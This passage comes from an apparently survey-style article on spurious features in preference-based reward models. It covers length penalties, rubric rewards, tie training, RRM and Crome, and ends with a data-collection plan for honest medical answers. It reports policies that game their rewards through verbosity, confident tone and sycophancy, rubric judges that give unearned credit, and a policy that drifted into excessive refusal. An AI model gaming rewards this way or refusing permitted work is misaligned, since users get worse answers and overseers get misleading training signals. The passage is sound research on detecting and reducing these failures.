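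The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and pushed the policy toward the confident tone that reward models favor. This is consistent with Fein and colleagues' earlier finding that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers. But Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favored confidence in these runs, and a more confident tone doesn't by itself explain the drop in accuracy. They also did not check whether the models had begun to refuse more questions.

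The size of the drop is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the effect of the weaker penalty could be due to chance. The experiment used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The researchers also measured sycophancy, which did not change significantly.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is more general. Miao and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of penalty on three other language models and a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policy's win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. Miao and colleagues gave examples of such refusals but did not measure how often they happened.

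Length also correlates with sycophancy in existing models. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favor endorsement. But the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the person's behavior had no reliable relation to length.

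### Re-testing published corrections

Some published corrections for length bias look less successful when researchers check the responses that the corrected reward models select. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two of these corrections on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of 64 responses from a small Llama model. One correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The other, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction inside the reward model that distinguishes long responses from short ones. Three of the researchers who ran the re-test had helped develop this correction.

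Subtracting the curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled all prompts from AlpacaEval. But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and for three reward models a preference for longer responses became a preference for shorter ones. Responses selected with the correction beat those selected without it for two reward models, lost for two, and roughly tied for the fifth, with all win rates within two points of 50%. On grade-school math, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

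Removing the internal direction worked better. It gave win rates of 51.5 to 54.4% for four reward models but 46.2% for the fifth, so whether the correction helps can depend on the reward model.

The study also surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward biases. In five, the trained policy's quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-tests above. In twelve others, the policy improved, but the results don't rule out a side effect on other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy sounded.

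Missing measurements do not show that these corrections failed. Nobody can fully meet the survey's standard, because a policy might exploit a feature that no one thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues accept this, and say that a developer can claim at most "no substitution within the measured panel". They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's responses, and trying the correction with at least two reference policies.

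### What preference rewards are still for

Preferences now supply only part of the reward in post-training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two other sources: automatic checks for mathematics and code, and rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response satisfies. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including those from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that large developers use rubrics and programmatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

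This leaves preferences for judging qualities that have no right answer and no obvious checklist. Lambert's examples include which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Creative writing also has such qualities, though the preferences need not come from people. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a model on creative writing without human preference data, using rewards based on judgments of which of two texts is better. People preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

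A reward based on a rubric can still be flawed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using an AI judge to check whether responses met the rubric criteria. To see whether the gains were real, they had three stronger models check the same responses. When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, all three stronger models rejected a growing share of the criteria it had newly marked as satisfied, rising from 39% to 65% in medicine. Typically, the response met only part of a criterion, or the judge gave credit for something the response never stated. With a much better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

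Even with the better judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that graded without it preferred the original. The trained policy's responses had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Most of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should include, so adding material was usually a safe way to gain points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found overoptimization under rubric rewards. On one benchmark, an independent measure of quality fell 22 points from its peak while the training score kept improving. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the weaknesses that policies exploit.

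An annotator who compares two whole responses can react to a fault the rubric doesn't mention. Preferences may therefore remain useful for testing models even when developers no longer train on them.

### Mixing data and reusing reward models

A developer who trains on several preference datasets can gain from their different strengths. In *RewardBench 2*, Skywork's data was particularly helpful for safety and for recognizing on-topic answers, while the Tulu 3 data was better for factual accuracy. Reward models trained on both scored higher on average than those trained on either alone, with every base model tested. But an average does not show what a reward model has learned where the datasets contradict each other, as they do about jokes. To find out, the developer has to train a policy on the mixture, at least briefly, and look for the disputed features in its responses to different kinds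 of prompts.

The prompts used to train the reward model also need to match those used to train the policy. When the researchers trained a reward model only on Skywork's data and then used it for PPO on Tulu's prompts, the policy was significantly worse. The effect was even stronger when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models. In that case, some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark improved the policy little or not at all, and changing the KL penalty did not fix this.

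This is a serious limitation for anyone who downloads a public reward model. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to use the same data and methods to train a new reward model instead, starting from a model in the policy's own family. The experiments used policies with 8 billion parameters and reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so it isn't clear how large the effect is in other settings. The downloaded model may be good enough for best-of-N.

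### Refreshing the data, and DPO

Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The theory by Aouad and colleagues also implies diminishing returns. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies an increase of only about 0.7 in the KL divergence, so a developer who doubles the data should not double the amount of optimization. The theory does not cover comparisons chosen to target the policy's current mistakes, which could help more than the same number of random ones.

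DPO has these problems too, because the policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2024) in which this implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on pairs like the training data, but substantially on responses that the trained model wrote. Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss made responses shorter, but length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings.

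*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier results in which models trained with DPO and similar methods also overoptimized, though a 6.9-billion-parameter model did so less than a 1-billion-parameter one. The loss on held-out pairs can keep falling after the responses have started to get worse, so developers who use DPO should sample responses at several points during training and have people, or a judge that played no part in labeling the data, compare them.

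## How can preference data be collected and corrected to avoid this?

A reward model gives weight to a spurious feature when that feature helps it predict the labels. Most remedies therefore change the data before labeling or add pairs afterward.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it can fix | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that features vary separately | A list of features, and a judge to mark them | Missing or rare combinations of features | Real texts with constructed labels |
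| Assigning prompts at random | Annotators who can judge other people's questions | Confounding by who the annotator is | Real texts with artificial labels |
| Collecting reasons | Extra annotator time | Doubt about why a response won | Simulated robots |
| Training on ties | Pairs known to be equally good | Weights that more data would not remove | Synthetic tasks and small language models |
| Adding mismatched or rewritten pairs | Shuffled data, or a capable language model | Reliance on style | Benchmarks, best-of-N and some DPO training |
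| Redesigning the reward model | Control over its training | Reliance on irrelevant information | Benchmarks and full RLHF |

### Before anyone labels a pair

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider the gold standard to be an experiment that randomly assigns prompts and responses to a representative group of people. Few collectors can afford to run the full experiment, but some parts of it cost little.

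Collectors can start by listing the core features they want to reward and the spurious ones that might predict the labels by accident. Omitting a core feature is probably more serious than omitting a spurious one. If collectors forget a core feature, they won't check whether the responses vary in it, and other features may get credit for its effect. But if they forget a spurious feature, some of the remedies below can still work on it.

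Next, an AI judge can mark which response has more of each feature in a few hundred unlabeled pairs. The collectors then count how often a core feature and a spurious one favor different responses, since only those pairs show which of the two matters. If the differences between responses in the two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.71, the features will conflict in a quarter of the pairs. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on that estimate is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious shortage of conflicting pairs.

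If there are too few conflicting pairs, collectors can produce more. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating two responses that differ in one chosen feature, and focusing on the features for which the reward model's estimates of their effect are most uncertain. This relies on language models to change one feature without changing the others, which they do imperfectly.

Randomly assigning prompts to annotators prevents confounding. Annotators can still write the prompts, as long as the collectors shuffle them before anyone judges the answers. In the experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness, mismatching 20% of the examples gave much of the benefit of mixing them fully. A collector who needs long conversations, where the person writing the prompts must also judge the answers, could therefore leave those unshuffled and shuffle only some of the single questions.

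When a judgment takes expertise, collectors should randomize only among people who have it, since a random member of the public can't tell whether a dose is safe. Where collectors can't randomize, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring what annotators wanted from their stated reasons, their background or their earlier conversations. This is weaker than randomization, because annotators may also differ in ways nobody recorded.

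### During labeling

Collectors can, at little cost, repeat about 5% of the items and store an anonymous identifier with every label. The identifiers help separate disagreement from error, and they also let collectors test a reward model on annotators whose labels it wasn't trained on.

Reasons cost more to collect, and it is less clear how to use them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, written reasons were less useful than ratings or choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to use reasons, called ReCouPLe, in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They tested it only on simulated robots, using reasons supplied by a program.

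In one set of tasks, a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always has the same color in training, so the labels can't show whether size or color matters. Every label comes with the reason "the cube is larger", which a language model turns into a list of numbers representing a direction. The reward model represents each movement of the arm with a similar list and splits it into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part predict which of two movements was chosen. In the stricter version of the method, training also pushes the remainder to score both movements equally, so that a cue such as color doesn't affect the score unless it lies along the reason's direction.

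When the researchers swapped the colors, the reward model trained with reasons was right 82% of the time on picking up a cube and 94% on placing one. A model trained on both tasks without reasons scored 60% and 82%. With four tasks, the gains were smaller, and accuracy on one task fell from 91% to 86%. When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, accuracy on picking was still 78%.

The reasons probably didn't do this alone. The larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other, and the reward model learned its description of movements during training. If the larger cube had always been red, the direction for "larger" could equally have come to represent redness. Reasons seem to help by linking comparisons in which the spurious feature differs, so the data still needs to include that variation. People's reasons are also less reliable than a program's, as the experiment with secretly swapped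 choices showed. For text, it is safer at present to use the reasons to check the labels and decide what to collect next.

### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in other ways, such as the same explanation with and without padding. Moya and colleagues add ties to ordinary preference data without changing the loss function. They let each response win half the time, which can be done by choosing the winner at random or by including the pair twice with opposite labels.

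Random labels may sound useless, but they have a systematic effect. Suppose the reward model scores the padded version 2 points higher.

1. If the label says that the padded version won, the model had already given this an 88% probability. Training widens the gap with a force of only 0.12.
2. If the label says that the plain version won, the model is surprised, and training narrows the gap with a force of 0.88.
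3. The two labels are equally common, so the average force is (0.88 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.38 toward a smaller gap.

For a reward gap of m, the average loss on a tie is

−½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

and the average force toward zero is ½ × tanh(m / 2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The force disappears only when the gap is zero. The two responses have the same core features, so changing the weights on those features would not affect the gap. Training can close it only by reducing spurious weights.

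In the earlier example, annotators always choose the correct response, which is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The table adds tied pairs whose responses differ only in length, and assumes the reward model can detect that they are equally correct.

| Share of ties in training | Weight on length | Weight on correctness | Accuracy on the original source | Accuracy if the correct response is longer in only 20% of pairs |
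|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 1.10 | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 1.16 | 1.04 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |

With 25% ties, correctness outweighs length and accuracy no longer depends on how the two are correlated, but accuracy on the original source falls by 5 points. Length also still has a weight of 0.89, so with β at 0.1, the best policy would make the longer of two equally correct responses over 7,000 times as likely as the shorter one, if they started out equally likely. Ties shrink a spurious weight, but only a dataset made up entirely of ties would remove it.

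Ties with larger differences work better. Moya and colleagues show that, for small reward gaps and under some simplifying assumptions, the share of the spurious weight that remains is at most

a / (a + t × k),

where a is the share of ordinary pairs, t is the share of ties, and k is the average squared spurious difference in the ties divided by that in the ordinary pairs. If k is 5, then 10% ties leave at most 64% of the weight and 25% leave at most 38%.

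The experiments fit this. In the hotel task, Llama 3.2 1B chose the better hotel only 64% of the time when the irrelevant details pointed to the worse one. Making ties 30% of the training set raised this to 87%, and accuracy on hotels like those in training stayed at 92%. When the tied hotels differed little in their irrelevant details, accuracy rose only to 77%. For the small neural networks, making ties 25% of the training set raised accuracy in the reversed test from about 25% to 70%, though ties helped little when the dataset was small.

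### Where ties come from, and how they can fail

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the blog post about this work, suggests letting annotators say that two responses are about equally good. Some companies seem to do this already but discard the ties. Developers can also ask a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, and have annotators verify the result. Near-ties work almost as well as exact ones. If the tied pairs vary widely, training on them also reduces weights on features that nobody has thought of.

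The alternative is to build pairs in which the better response has less of a known spurious feature. GPT-4o rewriting was used this way to repair five biases. Such a pair usually has a stronger effect than a tie, but training on these pairs can overcorrect. Ties avoid this because their effect shrinks as the weight on the spurious feature approaches zero.

The main weakness of ties is that somebody has to judge them. If annotators prefer longer responses, the longer response will often be slightly worse in the pairs they call equal. Training on those pairs would teach the reward model that length makes up for lower quality. According to the blog's discussion, ties can't improve a model beyond the most careful judgment available. They can still be worthwhile because experts can check a few hundred ties thoroughly, even if the ordinary labels come from people in a hurry.

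Disagreement between annotators is different from a tie. One group may strongly prefer the first response and another the second, and an average score of zero hides both preferences.

Ties may also hurt performance. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance on translation and summarization fell when ordinary DPO included tied pairs. It did not fall with two DPO variants that treat a tie as a third possible outcome with its own probability. Developers who add ties should therefore measure ordinary performance as well as robustness.

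Balancing the average style of preferred and rejected responses is not enough. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average difference in style, but acknowledges that a spurious weight can still arise through the second route, style's correlation with the core features. It relies on limiting how far training goes. In the example with correct and longer responses, canceling only the average difference in length would change the weight on length from 0.99 to −0.33, by the earlier formula.

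### Choosing the most useful ties

Some ties help more than others. If the reward model already scores both responses equally, training on the pair changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues propose training a model on the ordinary preferences, using it to score both responses in every candidate tie, and keeping the ties with the largest reward gap in either direction.

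In their theory, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m / 2), where m is the gap, so a tie with a gap of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. This result assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features and that the ties' spurious differences follow a normal distribution. A more exact method also estimates how the rest of the model would respond to each tie. It needs much more computation but did about equally well in most tests.

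The researchers trained language models with DPO on 5,000 ordinary comparisons and added ties from a pool of 2,000. In a new version of the hotel task, each tie showed the same hotel twice with different irrelevant details. In the other task, the safe answer always won and usually contained more blue diamond emojis. Each tie in that task paired two versions of the same safe answer, one with the emojis and one without. The table gives accuracy when the irrelevant features pointed to the wrong answer.

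| Task and model | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Llama 3.2 1B | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, Qwen3 4B | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Emojis, Llama 3.2 1B | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, Qwen3 4B | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

Without ties, accuracy on the hotels was 30.5% for Llama and 12.7% for Qwen. The Qwen results come from a single run. Adding the full set of ties did not lower accuracy on hotels like those in training, but with emojis it lowered Llama's accuracy on familiar data from 96.1% to 92.6%. Accuracy also depended on how the researchers used the ties. With all 2,000 hotel ties, training a fresh model on all the data gave 95.3%, while continuing from the already trained model gave 80.2%.

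The responses in these ties were constructed to be equal in quality. With real responses, a large reward gap might reflect a real difference in quality, which would mean the pair was wrongly labeled a tie. The rule would then select exactly the mislabeled pairs. A developer could have experts check only the selected ties, since those matter most.

### Pairs made by shuffling or rewriting

Two groups led by Google DeepMind researchers developed ways to make extra training pairs without first listing the spurious features. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) combine each prompt and its two responses with four responses written for other prompts. They label a response written for the prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and they label two responses written for other prompts as a tie. Each original pair yields 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six ties. If bold text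 is common among winners in the original data, it also appears in many losers and on both sides of ties in the new pairs.

The accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two responses directly rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. A policy trained with DPO on the improved model's judgments won 52.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, up from 33.5%. This is one of the few data remedies that researchers have tested by its effect on a language model trained on ordinary text.

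The method treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as spurious, including some real qualities. For example, clear writing is better than garbled writing whatever the question. Two answers to the wrong question also usually differ in content, so the theory of ties does not cover such pairs, as Moya and colleagues point out.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a four-step method that adds preference pairs in which an answer's quality has been changed.

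1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for the question, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites a weak answer to improve one quality, or a good answer to make one quality worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins.
3. The program attaches both original and rewritten pairs to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If improving an answer also made it longer, these ties discourage the reward model from giving credit for the length.
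4. A first reward model filters the new pairs, keeping those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Training data | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| With RRM's pairs | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
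| With Crome's pairs | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety, and Crome did worse on hard chat questions. Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 41% of the time and RRM's 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so we don't know whether the gains would hold under that much optimization.

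When an AI rewrites answers, it leaves patterns of its own, and if the rewritten answers won more often than they lost, the reward model could learn to favor the rewriting model's style. Including about as many worsened answers as improved ones reduces this risk. The researchers also tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and its variations may not resemble those in real responses. Pairing answers with an unrelated question creates ties without further rewriting, and these ties gave the best average on RewardBench. Ties made by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content worked best on a benchmark of altered wording and formatting.

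When a weaker open model did the rewriting, the advantage over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points for the version of the reward model that compares two responses directly. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from what the rewriting model had already learned about what makes an answer good.

### Changing the model instead of the data

A developer who can't collect more data can redesign the reward model. Yang and colleagues split the model's internal description of a response into two parts and compute the reward from only the first. A second output is trained to predict the label from the other part, while the description is trained to make that prediction fail. Another loss makes the two parts together preserve the original information, so the model can't discard what the reward doesn't use. Yang and colleagues report better reward accuracy and better policies after PPO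 on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

It is unclear why this method would remove a strong spurious feature, since it sorts information by whether it predicts the labels, and a spurious feature does predict them. If longer answers nearly always win, the training objective favors putting length in the part that determines the reward. The method also limits how much information that part can hold, which may explain the improvement when a feature predicts the labels only weakly. The experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggests that the method may not remove a strong spurious feature, since a similar design helped only after the data contained some mismatched examples.

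When a model labels its own new responses in repeated rounds, a slight preference can grow with each round. To limit this, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to guess which features decided each of the original human choices, then instructs the model to write responses that keep those features in the same proportions. Length bias also fell, although the method doesn't target it. But the method can only preserve the original mix of preferences, including any the developer doesn't want.

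### Who decides what is spurious?

None of these methods can determine from the labels alone whether people ought to care about a feature. Crome leaves part of this decision to a language model, RRM leaves it to a rule about prompts, and methods that use ties leave it to whoever says that two responses are equally good. Calling two responses equally good is easy to defend when the difference is a hotel's street number, but harder when it is warmth or a religious reference.

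The right length for an answer depends on the task, and extra length is valuable when it adds a warning that the shorter answer lacks. To teach a reward model to ignore only padding, collectors should therefore use ties in which both answers give the same information but one is padded. They also need ties for each type of task, because a model that learns to ignore length in summaries may not ignore it in medical advice.

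### A plan for honest medical answers

Suppose a small team wants a model to give honest answers to medical questions. The team has 20 clinicians for a few weeks and can pay for about 7,000 judgments. The numbers below are illustrative but consistent with each other.

1. **Features.** Define honesty as being accurate, sounding as confident as the evidence allows, correcting mistaken beliefs and including necessary warnings. List length, bullet points, jargon, warmth and agreement with the user as likely spurious features. Confidence belongs on the first list here, so the team must not make ties that differ in it.
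2. **Prompts.** Collect 1,000 questions, half from patients and half from clinicians. In 400 the user states a false belief, in 400 a true one, and in 200 none. Accurate answers then agree with some users and disagree with others. Include many questions with no settled answer, so that expressing doubt is sometimes right and sometimes evasive.
3. **Responses.** Make two pairs per question. One pair comes from ordinary sampling of the model that the team will train. For the other, ask the model for an accurate answer and one with a plausible medical error, and control their length. If the accurate answer is longer in 80% of the ordinary pairs, make it shorter in 80% of the designed ones. Length then predicts nothing overall, provided the reward model can't tell the two kinds of pair apart.
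4. **Check before paying.** Have an AI judge mark the features in 300 pairs, and a clinician check some of its marks. If accuracy conflicts with any spurious feature in fewer than a quarter of the pairs, replace some of the responses.
5. **Labeling.** Send each of the 2,000 pairs to three clinicians chosen at random from those qualified to judge it, and never to the person who wrote the question. That is 300 pairs each, plus 15 repeats. Let them look up facts and answer "equal" or "both unacceptable". Ask which answer is more honest by the team's definition, not which they like. On a quarter of the pairs, ask them to mark the claim that decided it. Keep every label, with the clinician's identifier and specialty.
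6. **Ties.** Take 800 answers that the clinicians found accurate. Have a model rewrite each one twice with the same medical content, for example once padded and once brief, so that any trace of rewriting appears on both sides. Train a first reward model on the ordinary pairs and select the 500 ties with the largest reward gaps. A clinician then checks each of these for changes in content. Add the ones that pass, with balanced labels, and train a new reward model from the start. If all 500 pass, ties make up 20% of the training set.
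7. **Jargon.** Clinicians may find technical language clear when patients don't. Ask a separate group of patients which of two equally accurate versions they understand better. If they clearly prefer plain language, treat those pairs as preferences instead of ties.
8. **Test the reward model.** Set aside some questions from the start, along with all the labels from a few clinicians. Report accuracy separately for pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter, plainer or disagrees with the user. Change one spurious feature at a time in new answers and measure how far the reward moves. Include answers from models that wrote none of the training data.
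9. **Test the policy.** Train the language model and have clinicians who took no part in the labeling compare 400 of its answers with the original model's, without knowing which is which. This gives a margin of error of about 5 points. Also measure errors, length, stated confidence, refusals and agreement with false beliefs, and decide beforehand which results would stop a release.

If the policy becomes wordy although the reward model passed its tests, the team should make ties from the policy's new answers and repeat the sixth step. If the policy confidently gets facts wrong, more ties are unlikely to help. The team then needs more pairs of a cautious, accurate answer and a confident, wrong one, judged by people with enough time to check.
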